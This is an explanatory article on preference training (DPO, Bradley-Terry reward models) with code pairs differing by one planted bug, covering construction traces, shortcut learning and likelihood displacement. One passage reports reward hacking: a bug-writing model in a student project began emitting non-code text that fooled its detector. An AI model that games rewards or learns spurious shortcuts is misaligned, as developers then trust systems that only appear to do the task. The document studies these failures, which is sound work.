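# Training on pairs of programs that differ by one planted bug, and the risk that models learn the traces of planting

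## Preference training and the single-bug pair

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between answers. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Developers use preference training after a model's first, much longer training on raw text, to make its answers more helpful, safer or more accurate. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as a standard technique for models that write code.

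An easy way to make preference pairs for code is to copy a working program, put one bug into the copy, and label the original chosen and the copy rejected. Making the copy in such a single-bug pair can introduce other differences, and a model can learn those without learning much about bugs, even though the pair looks like a very clean comparison between good and bad code.

### Scores, margins and DPO

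A reward model learns from preference pairs to score an answer, or to pick the better of two. In the common scoring version, developers add a small layer to a language model, and this layer outputs a single number r for a prompt and an answer. The training data contain only which answer in each pair was preferred, so training needs a formula that connects scores to preferences. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons.

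Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, derives it from hidden strengths. Every item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e^r, divide top and bottom by the winner's term, and the formula becomes

$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

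The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. If the model scores the rejected answer one point higher, the margin is −1 and the probability is 27%. Training makes the labels in the data as probable as possible by minimizing −log P averaged over all pairs. For one pair, this loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3.

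The formula depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, so the formula represents whether one answer is better than the other, not whether either is correct. It also doesn't represent *why* one answer is better. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things compressed into a single score. Any feature that regularly separates chosen from rejected answers can widen the margin, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

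Developers can use the finished reward model to train another model by rewarding answers that score well. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, instead trains the language model directly on the pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the language model can also serve as the reward model. For each pair, DPO makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before the training. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the shift in each answer's probability from that copy replaces its score. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight. The method spread in large part because it needs only one loss on a fixed set of pairs, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

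### One function, one bug

The Python function below returns the last position of the value `t` in the list `xs`, or −1 if `t` does not occur.

```python
def last_index(xs, t):
    for i in range(len(xs)-1, -1, -1):
        if xs[i] == t:
            return i
    return -1
```

The loop walks backwards from the end of the list. Python's `range` stops just *before* its second argument, so a second argument of −1 makes position 0 the last one that the loop checks. Now the copy:

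```python
def last_index(xs, t):
    for i in range(len(xs)-1, 0, -1):
        if xs[i] == t:
            return i
    return -1
```

With 0 in that place, the loop ends at position 1 and never checks position 0. For `last_index([7, 2], 7)`, the original correctly returns 0, but the copy returns −1, as if the list had no 7 in it.

The copy fails exactly when position 0 is the only place where `t` occurs. Both versions return 1 on `[2, 7]`, and they also agree on `[7, 7]`. A few careless tests or a hurried reader would miss the bug.

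A planted bug is a fault deliberately inserted into working code by a person, a language model or a fixed rule. A rule such as "move the bound of a range by one" produces what software testers call a mutant, a copy of a program with one mechanical change. A natural bug is one that a programmer or a model made unintentionally. Planted and natural bugs can differ. *BugPilot* (2025), a project that generates bugs to train software-repair agents, reports that deliberately inserted bugs lack variety and are mostly much simpler than those in real projects.

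### Why anyone would want such pairs

The first advantage of single-bug pairs is that their preference labels are free, because whoever planted the bug knows which program has it. This assumes that the original works and that the edit changes what the program does, but running tests can check much of this. Human preference labels are expensive and slow to collect. Lambert estimates that even a *smaller* contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and is typically delivered over six weeks, with a good share of the early batches thrown away. Free labels make large collections practical. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) drew on a public set of 54,024 preference pairs for code with transplanted bugs.

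The builder also knows where the fault is. An ordinary label on two long answers gives one bit of information, A or B, without the reason for the choice. In the `last_index` pair, the fault is in the second argument of `range`, so the builder can check whether a model that flags the copy has identified the right line. Variants of DPO that concentrate training on error-prone stretches of code could also use the fault's location to select those stretches.

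The two programs in a single-bug pair solve the same problem with the same algorithm, the same variable names and nearly the same number of characters. Ordinary pairs differ far more. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) measured several common types of preference data for chat by edit distance, the number of tokens (word pieces) inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one answer into the other. The averages ran from 370 to 542, compared with one or two for the `last_index` pair.

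Those hundreds of differences can harm training. In one set-up, Huang and Goyal always took the chosen answer from a stronger model and the rejected answer from a weaker one. Two small Llama models trained with DPO on these pairs did worse than before on three of four benchmark scores. The trained models picked up the stronger model's habits of style, such as using more emojis. Across the experiments, pairs with a larger edit distance tended to produce smaller improvements (a correlation of −0.51). This result favours single-bug pairs, but the correlation is moderate and comes from chat data and small models, so it is only weak evidence about code.

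Pairs of programs can have the same problem. The benchmark in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) tests whether a judge can tell correct code from wrong code on 660 pairs. Each pair contains a correct program written by a human and a failed attempt by a language model. A judge could do well by recognizing human-written code, without checking whether either program is correct.

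Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO-Sol*, built pairs for training models to write smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. They argue that a heavily corrupted program is too easy to tell from the original, so a model trained with DPO may learn only a shallow distinction, while an edit to comments or formatting doesn't change the program's behaviour and so teaches little about it. They therefore want a small edit with a large effect. For example, if a withdrawal function is meant only for the owner, deleting the one line that checks the caller lets anyone empty the contract.

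### The comment that gives it away

Every original in the training set might have an explanatory comment that is missing from its buggy copy. In `last_index`, for example, the comment might be "walk backwards, so the first match is the last position". This could happen by accident if a builder asked a language model to rewrite each program with a bug in it and the model dropped the comments.

The rule "prefer the commented code" now gets every training pair right. So does the rule "prefer the code that checks every position", at least on pairs with this kind of bug, but it takes far more work to apply. The loss doesn't distinguish the two rules, because both produce a wide margin in the right direction on every pair. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection doesn't distinguish them either, because those pairs have the same comments in the same places. The difference appears only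 later, when the comments no longer mark the correct program. The comment rule can't choose between two uncommented programs, and if only the buggy program has comments, it picks that one every time.

A *construction trace* is any regular difference between chosen and rejected code that comes from how the pair was made and not from the fault. The missing comments are one example, and odd spacing or a consistent change in length would also count. A *shortcut* is a rule a model may learn that predicts the label in the training data but fails where the construction trace is absent or reversed. Finding a trace in the data does not prove that a model has learned the shortcut.

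Traces of planting are sometimes hard to distinguish from the fault itself. Suppose the builder plants bugs only by changing −1 to 0 inside a `range`. A model could then also score perfectly with the rule "distrust a backward loop that stops at 0". This rule does depend on the faulty text, but it wrongly flags loops that should stop at 0, such as one that compares each element, `xs[i]`, with the one before it, `xs[i-1]`.

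At least one reward model scores code higher when it has comments. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) used a public reward model, made for general chat, to score solutions to 353 short Python problems in four versions: correct or buggy, with or without comments. Comments did not change the unit test results, but they raised the score of correct code by 0.083 and of buggy code by 0.154, so a commented buggy solution (−0.955) scored higher than an uncommented correct one (−0.984). This model had not trained on single-bug pairs, so the result is not evidence that it learned anything from planting. The result does make the comment scenario realistic, and preference data in actual use have contained cruder giveaways than comments.

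The buggy copy can also be the one with extra text. In Wang and colleagues' withdrawal example, as printed, the rejected contract includes a comment stating that their tool removed the owner check. The comment is presumably for human readers, but it would be a very obvious trace if left in the training data.

### Three uses of planted bugs

Planted bugs can train a code writer, a judge of code or a critic, and a shortcut does different damage in each.

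**A code writer** is a model that produces programs. Wang and colleagues' contract generator is one, and DPO pushes it towards the original contract and away from the altered copy. Their results suggest that the kind of edit matters. With the Qwen2.5-Coder model, BLEU, a measure of textual overlap with a reference contract, was 38.7 before DPO. It fell to 37.7 when the rejected copies had mostly cosmetic changes, but rose to 39.0 with generic changes such as flipped comparisons and to 41.3 with edits aimed at the weak spots of smart contracts. Their other metric also measures similarity to the reference, so these results don't show that the new contracts contain fewer bugs. Some of the pairs also differ by more than one bug, because the tool alters about a tenth of the eligible places in a contract, with a minimum of one, and so makes several edits to a long contract. A code writer that had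 learned the comment trace would write more comments without writing better loops.

A judge of code scores programs or picks the better of two. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that writes out its reasoning before it names a winner. Of its roughly 72,000 training pairs, 8,000 came from a collection called Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains deliberately introduced bugs. The instructions tell the judge to solve a coding problem itself before comparing the answers, but the reward in the reinforcement learning stage depends only on the final verdict. The reward is +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not, so a correct verdict based on a stray comment earns the same +1 as one based on finding the bug. *RightDiff* (2026), another judge trained partly on this collection, notes that comments about the errors were removed from the pairs so that style would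 not reveal the label. Developers also use judges to train other models, which can pick up a judge's shortcuts.

**A critic** reads code and writes down the faults it finds, so a verdict alone is not enough. It need not see pairs. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a close relative of the critic gets one program and must either answer CORRECT or give a counterexample, an input on which the program goes wrong. For the faulty `last_index`, the call with `[7, 2]` and `7` would do. The faulty programs are 7,358 mutants of short Python programs, some made by off-by-one changes to ranges, and each fails at least one hidden test. Half of the training prompts contain correct programs, since a model that saw only broken ones could learn to call everything broken. CORRECT earns 0.3 on any program, right or wrong. A counterexample earns a separate reward if the program fails on that input and nothing otherwise.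 The model could still learn from a construction trace when to give up the guaranteed 0.3, but the trace would not supply the input that breaks the program.

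## How the pairs are made and checked

To make a single-bug pair, a builder chooses a correct program, plants a bug in a copy, checks that the copy behaves differently, cleans up the text and assigns the labels. Most of the published detail about these steps comes from projects that plant bugs to train or test code-repair models. Those projects also need a working program and a broken copy, so their methods also work for making preference pairs, and leave the same traces in them.

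### Choosing a correct program

The original program in each pair has to work, but published reference solutions sometimes don't. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) started from BigCodeBench, a public set of Python tasks. Each task comes with unit tests, which call the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They removed 26 tasks whose reference solutions failed their own tests, which left 1,114.

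In a large codebase, the builder also has to choose where the bug will go. Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Synth*, picked functions in proportion to the number of tests that run them, so a function run by six tests was three times as likely to get a bug as one run by two. They reasoned that heavily tested code matters more to the program, and that bugs in lightly tested code tend to be trivial.

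This choice can make the edits more likely to fall in certain parts of the programs. A model can then learn where to look for the bug, although position alone doesn't show which of the two programs was altered. If all the training bugs are in heavily tested code, the model may never learn to check the rest.

### Planting by fixed rules

The oldest method applies a mechanical rule to the text or structure of the program. Three common rules do the following to `last_index`, the function that returns the last position of `t` in `xs`:

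| Rule | Original | Mutant | What the mutant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a comparison | `if xs[i] == t:` | `if xs[i] != t:` | Returns the last position that does *not* hold `t` |
| Move a bound by one | `range(len(xs)-1, -1, -1)` | `range(len(xs)-1, 0, -1)` | Never checks position 0 |
| Drop a condition | `if xs[i] == t: return i` | `return i` | Returns the last position of any non-empty list |

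In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) used 13 rules for altering code to plant bugs in 128 Python projects. Their software parses a function into a syntax tree, a nested outline of its statements and expressions. It checks that the rule can apply (a rule that removes loops needs a loop), changes the tree, and turns it back into text. The method costs almost nothing to run. About 40% of the altered functions broke at least one existing test.

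Bugs planted by fixed rules come from a narrow set of edit types. A model could more or less memorize 13 kinds of edit. Pham and colleagues also complain that bugs made by rules are often trivial or unrealistic.

Editing code through its syntax tree can leave another trace. Python's standard syntax tree doesn't record comments or spacing, so code rebuilt from it has no comments and a uniform layout. If the builder pairs the rebuilt copy with the untouched original, a model can again use comments to tell them apart. Rebuilding the original the same way would avoid this.

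### Asking a language model for a subtle bug

A builder can instead show a language model the working function and ask it to break it. (Paid programmers can do this too, at a much higher price.) For `last_index`, a model might change one operator:

```python
        if xs[i] is t:
```

In Python, `==` compares values, while `is` checks whether both sides are the same object in memory. Standard Python keeps one shared object for each small whole number, so the copy that uses `is` still works on `[7, 2]`. It can miss a match with large numbers, or with strings that the program builds as it runs. Programmers do make this mistake, but few lists of fixed rules would include changing `==` to `is`.

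Yang and colleagues had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, plant the bugs. They told it to write a logical bug that would break existing tests and be hard to notice, without changing the function's signature. Each request also included three suggestions drawn at random from a list of nine, such as mishandling an empty list or silently ignoring an error, which made the bugs more varied. About 56% of these copies broke a test, and each attempt cost 0.38 cents.

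When a model plants the bug, the characteristic trace is a comment announcing it. Yang and colleagues noticed that the model tended to add such comments unless explicitly forbidden, so they banned them in the prompt. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a similar prompt with the same ban and a changing list of bug types.

Bans like this respond to a real problem. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) examined DebugBench, a set of programs into which GPT-4 had planted bugs. Some contained the comment "Here is the bug", and one had a variable called `unclosedString` whose value mentioned the bug. More than half of the Python programs (832 of 1,414) did not parse.

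Another way to avoid announcements is to never mention bugs to the model. Yang and colleagues and Pham and colleagues deleted the body of a function, asked a model to write it again, and kept the attempts that failed a test. In one of Pham and colleagues' examples, the model rewrote a decoding function without the error handling for invalid data, a mistake human programmers also make. Such bugs are close to natural ones, but the new function can differ from the old one throughout. In Yang and colleagues' data, the median rewrite changed 24 lines, compared with three for a bug planted on request, so most rewrites make poor single-bug pairs.

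### Using past bugs as a guide

A model asked for "a subtle bug" can only draw on bugs it has already learned. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) makes this objection to prompting in general, and instead trains a bug-writing model on real software fixes so that it learns the mistakes programmers make.

A cheaper version guides an ordinary model with a taxonomy, meaning a sorted list of bug types. Stepanewk (2025), in *Scaling Code Repair with LLM-Generated Synthetic Bugs*, a Princeton senior thesis, built the taxonomy automatically from existing bug data. For each correct snippet, the pipeline looks up the most relevant bug types and asks a language model to plant one, showing it a few examples written as diffs (lists of removed and added lines). If the relevant type for `last_index` were "wrong value returned when nothing is found", the model might produce this:

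```diff
-    return -1
+    return None
```

A caller that compares the result with −1 would now treat a missing value as found. Stepanewk puts the cost of a million examples at under $1,000. A small Llama model trained to repair these bugs did nearly as well as one trained on the same number of bugs made by people, which suggests that the planted bugs were fairly realistic.

Szalontai and colleagues trained a model directly on human mistakes instead of using the taxonomy. They collected wrong answers to programming problems, each followed by a right answer from the same person, and kept 10,310 pairs in which the two programs were similar. The model learned to write only the diff from the right program to the wrong one. Earlier, when they asked models for the whole buggy program, many returned the original unchanged.

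Taxonomies can also supply better fixed rules. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) bases its rules on errors students made in Prolog, a logic programming language. One rule deletes a recursive call, so a function meant to process a whole list stops after the first element.

All of these methods reproduce the mix of edit types in the bugs they learned from. Choi and colleagues compared bugs from four sources: human annotators, humans editing a model's faulty code, and two models making their own mistakes. The smaller of the two models mostly made type errors and misused library functions, while the larger one more often missed edge cases. When they summarized each edit numerically, the most similar edits tended to come from the same source. A model could therefore become good at recognizing one source's bugs but be much worse at recognizing another's.

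### Training a model to write bugs that a detector misses

A 2025 student project from a Stanford course used reinforcement learning to produce bugs that are harder to detect. The students started with two copies of a very small code model (half a billion parameters). One copy, the bug writer, rewrote correct solutions to short Python problems. The other, the detector, estimated the probability D that a program was an original. The bug writer first learned to imitate 13 fixed rules, then earned rewards for breaking the program, fooling the detector and staying close to the original.

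With s for the similarity to the original, from 0 to 1, the reward was

$$
\text{reward} = \begin{cases} -\log\big[(1-D)(1-s)\big] & \text{if the copy fails a test or does not compile,} \\ D + s - 3 & \text{if it still passes,} \end{cases}
$$

leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A copy that still works earns at most −1, however convincing it looks. A broken copy with s = 0.95 earns about 3.7 if the detector is undecided (D = 0.5), and about 5.3 if the detector is 90% sure that it is an original. The detector kept training too, on originals and broken copies, so that the bug writer had to keep improving.

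With up to five tries per problem, the bug writer broke 89% of the training programs, and the broken copies were about 95% similar to the originals. In one of them the whole bug is the last character:

```python
    return [list(ele) for ele in list(zip(*lst))]   # original
    return [list(ele) for ele in list(zip(*lst)))   # copy
```

This is easy to overlook, but it is a syntax error, which Python itself reports before running anything.

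After about four hours, training failed because of reward hacking, where a model raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend. The bug writer started to produce text that wasn't code. In one case it repeated the first line of a function and then added a string of Russian characters. That output failed the tests, and the detector, which had not been trained on anything like it, gave it a high score. The students went back to a version saved before the failure.

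They then paired the originals with the copies with planted bugs and trained a small model on the pairs with DPO. Its pass@1, the share of test problems solved on the first attempt, rose from 36.5% to 42.0%. DPO on copies from the fixed rules reached 41.5%, or roughly two fewer problems solved out of about 400. The results are mild evidence that training on single-bug pairs helps a small model write code, but almost no evidence that the elaborate bug writer beats the fixed rules.

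The students' own count of the edits also shows a clear trace of planting. The most common edit, with 154 of 428 labels, was commenting out a line of working code, followed by renaming variables, with 103. Adding one `#` hardly lowers the similarity score, which probably explains why the bug writer used this edit so often, but a model that learned to distrust code with a commented-out line would have a very effective shortcut on these pairs. Of the 385 copies, 44 were identical to the originals. If those stayed in the training data, they taught the model nothing, because two identical answers always have a margin of zero.

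Other projects reward the bug writer based on how well a repair model fixes the bug. In Choi and colleagues' version, the repair model makes four attempts. The bug writer earns 1 if some succeed and some fail, and loses 0.2 if all succeed or all fail. It loses 1 if the buggy copy doesn't run or passes every test. The bugs got harder but less realistic, because a failing test shows that a program is broken but not whether a person would make that mistake. The repair model at first got better at fixing human bugs, then got worse. Adding a reward for bugs that resembled a reference set of 900, together with some training on that set, raised the repair model's average success rate from 29.1% to 36.1%.

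*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) adds a source of more natural bugs by using the repair model's failed attempts as new buggy programs. *SWE-growth* (2026) compares a trained bug writer with a frozen one. In one JavaScript project, a strong "teacher" model fixed the trained writer's bug in all four attempts and a weaker "student" fixed it in two, which leaves the student something to learn. The teacher fixed the frozen writer's bug in only one of four attempts.

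### Checking that the behaviour changed

A builder who has tests runs them on both programs. The original must pass all of them, and the copy must fail at least one. Two changes to `last_index` show why the second half of this check matters and where it falls short. The first swaps the two sides of the comparison, which is one of Yang and colleagues' 13 rules:

```python
        if t == xs[i]:
```

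For ordinary values, this copy gives the same answer as the original on every input. Software testers call it an *equivalent mutant*. No test can distinguish it from the original, so a builder who requires a failing test will discard it. Without that check, the builder will label a correct program "rejected", and a model trained on the pair can learn only a superficial difference in the text.

When Szalontai and colleagues prepared the human mistakes for their bug writer, they tried to catch edits that merely rearrange a line. They sorted the characters in the removed and added lines and discarded pairs in which the sorted versions were too similar. They also cite a comparison on Java code in which bugs from language models behaved more like real bugs than bugs made by rules did, but more often failed to compile or changed nothing.

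The second change moves the bound of the loop in the other direction:

```python
    for i in range(len(xs)-1, -2, -1):
```

The loop now runs one step too many and reads `xs[-1]`. In Python that is the last element, which the loop has already checked, so the extra step finds nothing new. An empty list has no last element, so the copy crashes where the original returns −1. Tests with `[2, 7]`, `[7, 2]` and `[7, 7]` all pass, and only a test with an empty list catches the bug.

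With a test suite that weak, the builder discards this copy as harmless, which wastes a good pair but adds no false label to the data. The label error comes from treating a passed suite as proof that a program is correct. If the builder had started from the version with −2, that version would have passed and become the chosen program despite its bug. Changing its bound by one could then turn −2 back into −1 and fix the bug. If the builder didn't test the changed copy, the correct program would become the rejected one.

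Yang and colleagues asked a language model to plant bugs in copies of programs, and 44% of the copies broke no test. Some of those copies contained no real bug and others had a bug in code that the tests didn't cover, but test results can't distinguish between the two.

Builders often also restrict what counts as a failure. Choi and colleagues rejected copies that failed because of a syntax error, a missing import or an undefined name, since such faults are too easy. But tests can't filter out unnatural bugs. For example, the student-error rules sometimes produce Prolog code that compares an empty list with a number. No student would write this, but Prolog accepts it, and it passes the check because it changes the test results.

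Requiring a failing test favours obvious bugs in well-tested code. The bugs that Choi and colleagues' annotators planted caused 66% of the unit tests to fail on average, and almost a third caused every test to fail. The version of `last_index` with −2 would rarely make it into such a collection.

### Cleaning the text

Cleaning should remove differences that have nothing to do with the fault. Before training their bug-writing model, Szalontai and colleagues ran both the correct and the buggy programs through *black*, a tool that rewrites Python code in one standard layout. Otherwise the diffs would have been full of changed spaces and line breaks. Later they generated ten candidate buggy versions of each of 3,438 correct programs. They removed any that were duplicates, didn't parse, were identical to the original, passed all tests or were less than 80% similar to the original. This left 12,629,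 a little over a third.

Both programs have to be cleaned in the same way. If only the copy goes through the formatter, its tidy layout marks it as the rejected one. Comments are harder to handle. Removing comments about the error is sensible, as in Code-Preference-Pairs, but if a builder strips every comment from the copy and leaves those in the original, the missing comments identify the copy. Yang and colleagues used their prompt to ban comments about the bug, partly because finding and deleting them afterwards is awkward.

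### Assigning the label

A pair's label doesn't always correspond to a single bug. Yang and colleagues encouraged their model to plant several bugs in longer functions, and Choi and colleagues asked for "one or a few". When a pair has several planted bugs, the original is still the better program, but no single faulty line accounts for the difference.

If a judge reads both programs at once, the builder has to randomize which one comes first. If the original always came first, the judge could get every pair right by picking the first program.

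### The planted bugs in Themis-CodePreference

Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) applied many of these steps on a large scale in *Themis*. Their collection, Themis-CodePreference, appeared in May 2026 and contains more than 350,000 preference pairs in eight programming languages. They built it to train reward models that score code for correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. The largest part, about 127,000 pairs, comes from changes programmers made to public code. The part with planted bugs, Bugged-Instruct, has 54,969 pairs, roughly a sixth of the total.

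For Bugged-Instruct, Paul and colleagues took programming problems with existing solutions from four public training sets and asked a language model to break the solutions. The prompt presented the task as writing a repair contest. It told the model to introduce functional, logical or algorithmic bugs, keep the visible structure of the code as far as possible, and avoid names or comments that hinted at a bug. The model also had to explain its bugs in a separately marked block after the program, so that the explanation didn't have to go in the code.

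The filters then applied to the whole collection:

- They removed samples longer than 4,096 tokens and programs with a trivially shallow syntax tree.
- They removed prompts that were not in English, or that a simple language model found so improbable that they were probably garbled.
- They removed near-duplicates with MinHash, a method that estimates how much two texts overlap from short fingerprints, using a similarity threshold of 75%.
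- They removed any sample whose prompt shared a run of 13 words with a prompt in one of five benchmarks, so that later test scores would not reflect memorized questions.

These filters deal with length, language and repetition, but none checks the planted bug. Paul and colleagues don't describe running tests on this part of the collection, so an unknown number of the rejected programs may be equivalent mutants. The omission is understandable because much real code can't run on its own, and they argue that relying on tests would limit training to the small share that can.

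The prompt also allowed small syntax errors. An unmatched bracket is a real bug rather than a construction trace, but a model can learn to spot one without working out what the program does.

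## What the loss learns from two nearly identical programs

Even a carefully checked single-bug pair provides only two texts and a label for training. What a model learns depends on how the loss turns that label into changes to the model's weights.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

For a prompt x, a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, DPO minimizes

$$
L = -\log \text{sigmoid}(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)}\right].
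$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen copy, and m is the margin. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. The smaller β is, the further the probabilities have to shift to produce a given margin. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and every pair has a margin of 0.

Training follows the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest change in the loss. Each step changes the weights in proportion to

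$$
\beta \cdot \text{sigmoid}(-m) \cdot \big[\nabla \log \pi(c\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(r\mid x)\big].
$$

The first term in the brackets raises the chosen answer's probability, and the second lowers the rejected answer's. The sigmoid factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but 0.05 at a margin of 3, so a pair the model already separates well has little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate if they left this factor out.

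### Token by token through last_index

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log probability of a program is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and everything before it. The two versions of `last_index` differ only in the second argument of `range`:

```python
    for i in range(len(xs)-1, -1, -1):   # original, chosen
    for i in range(len(xs)-1, 0, -1):    # copy, rejected
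```

The two programs have the same prompt and the same text up to `len(xs)-1,`, so the tokens in that text have equal probabilities in both. The subtraction removes their contributions exactly from the margin and the gradient. The loss doesn't directly raise or lower these probabilities, but they can still drift because all tokens share the same weights.

The direct signal comes from the edited token. (This example treats `-1` as one token, though some models split it into two.) Suppose the frozen copy gives `-1` a probability of 90% at this point and `0` a probability of 8%, and training moves these to 95% and 2%. The chosen token contributes log(0.95/0.90), or 0.05, and the rejected token contributes −log(0.02/0.08), or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 1.44, about 0.14, so the model's implied probability that the original is better has risen from 50% to only 54%.

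Almost all of that margin comes from making `0` less likely, and on pairs like this DPO mostly teaches a model to avoid the wrong token. The correct token was already probable, so even raising its probability to 100% would add only 0.11 before multiplying by β. To reach a margin of 3 through this one position, training would have to make `0` about ten trillion times less likely than before.

The tokens after the edit are the same in both programs, but they follow different text. The model may assign `return i` a slightly higher probability after a correct loop than after a faulty one, so the terms for these tokens cancel only in part. Training can use them to widen the margin without making the bug less likely, for example by lowering the probability of ordinary code that follows a `0` in the `range`.

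In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model correct a small model's wrong maths answers with edits of different sizes, then compared the log probabilities of the corrected and wrong versions. The changed stretches accounted for 94–95% of the gap, and the shared text after the first edit accounted for the remaining 5–6%. Even the smallest edits averaged 276 tokens, though, so the shared text could account for more of the gap after a one-token bug.

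DPO may also waste part of each update on text unrelated to the mistake. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this *gradient dilution* in *TAB-PO*. They trained models to extract facts from text as JSON records, where a right and a wrong answer may differ by one label and share all the brackets and field names. A visible share of the updates from DPO and several of its variants went to the shared formatting. Text before the first difference cancels exactly, so any net waste must come from text after it.

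Plain DPO also did poorly on these near-copies. On a set of patients' messages to clinics, it lowered the main labelling score of four of six models compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The biggest drop was 5.1 points, in the smallest model.

### How the correct program can become less likely

The DPO loss depends on the difference between the two programs' log probabilities, so it can fall while both programs become less likely. If the log probability of the original drops by 4 and that of the buggy copy by 17, the margin rises by 13β and the loss falls, even though the model is now less likely to write the correct program.

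Pal and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *Smaug* (2024) and linked it to pairs with a small edit distance, which would include nearly every single-bug pair. Their method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty to the loss. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the penalty as a way to keep log likelihoods high on such data.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named the effect *likelihood displacement* and showed that it can occur even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B, a small model, to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average and made "Yes" much more likely.

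The formula for one gradient step shows how this can happen. Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the two log probabilities. The step goes in the direction g_c − g_r, so the chosen answer's log probability changes approximately in proportion to

$$
g_c \cdot (g_c - g_r) = \lVert g_c \rVert^2 - g_c \cdot g_r.
$$

If the two gradients overlap so much that the second term is larger than the first, the push against the rejected answer also lowers the probability of the chosen one. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this dependence *gradient entanglement*, a name it credits to earlier work.

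A made-up example with two coordinates shows where the lost probability goes. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the token's score is the dot product of that list with the model's internal state. Let the first coordinate stand for negation and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, −1). Training for "No" over "Never" moves the internal state along the difference between them, which is (0, −1) because the negation they share cancels. A step of that length lowers the score of "Never" by 1, leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 1. If "Never" was already unlikely, most of the probability that "Yes" gains comes from "No".

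Razin and colleagues found the same effect in a realistic safety exercise. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers the model wrote itself. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. But the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Text similarity did not predict which pairs caused the trouble. Razin and colleagues sorted chat data by edit distance, trained on groups of 512 pairs, and found no clear relation with displacement. A score based on the model's internal states ranked the groups perfectly:

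$$
\text{CHES} = S_c \cdot S_r - \lVert S_c \rVert^2,
$$

where S_c and S_r are the sums of the internal states over the chosen and rejected answers. Higher scores went with larger drops for the chosen answer.

A single-bug pair may be dangerous, judging by its likely score. Two identical answers score 0, the highest possible value when both sums have the same magnitude, so a program and its near-copy should score close to that maximum. The experiment on edit distance gives little reassurance, because chat answers almost never differ by a single token. But Razin and colleagues did not test near-identical programs, and the score may be a poor guide to them because the opening text the two programs share cancels exactly.

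Later papers also find that displacement is common, but they differ on its cause. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both chosen and rejected answers on a test set became far less likely after DPO, and also pointed to the similarity between the answers in each pair. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair raised the chosen answer's probability, but updates from many pairs interfered with each other. Updates from single-bug pairs could easily interfere in the same way. For example, one pair may teach the model to avoid `0` as the end of a backward loop, while the correct program in the next pair may have a `0` there.

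The decline also tends to continue once it starts. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. A modified loss, which ties an answer more tightly to the frozen copy as the answer's probability drops, cut this share to 4.21%. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traced a significant part of the drop in probability to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities collapsed, rather than to an even decline across the answer.

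A drop in a correct program's probability does no harm if that probability moves to another correct program, so where it goes matters more than the drop itself. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier findings that DPO tends to hurt performance on maths and reasoning, and observes that only a few answers to such problems are correct. Coding problems have more correct answers, since a function can be written in many ways, but a random change to a working program is still more likely to break it than to produce another working one.

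The usual remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term, which rewards the model for assigning high probability to correct text. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that such a term largely stopped the probability of the chosen answers from falling, although the models still lost ability on some tasks outside the training target. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusals further. This filtering doesn't suit single-bug pairs, because it removes the pairs with the most similar answers first.

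### Restricting the loss to the changed tokens

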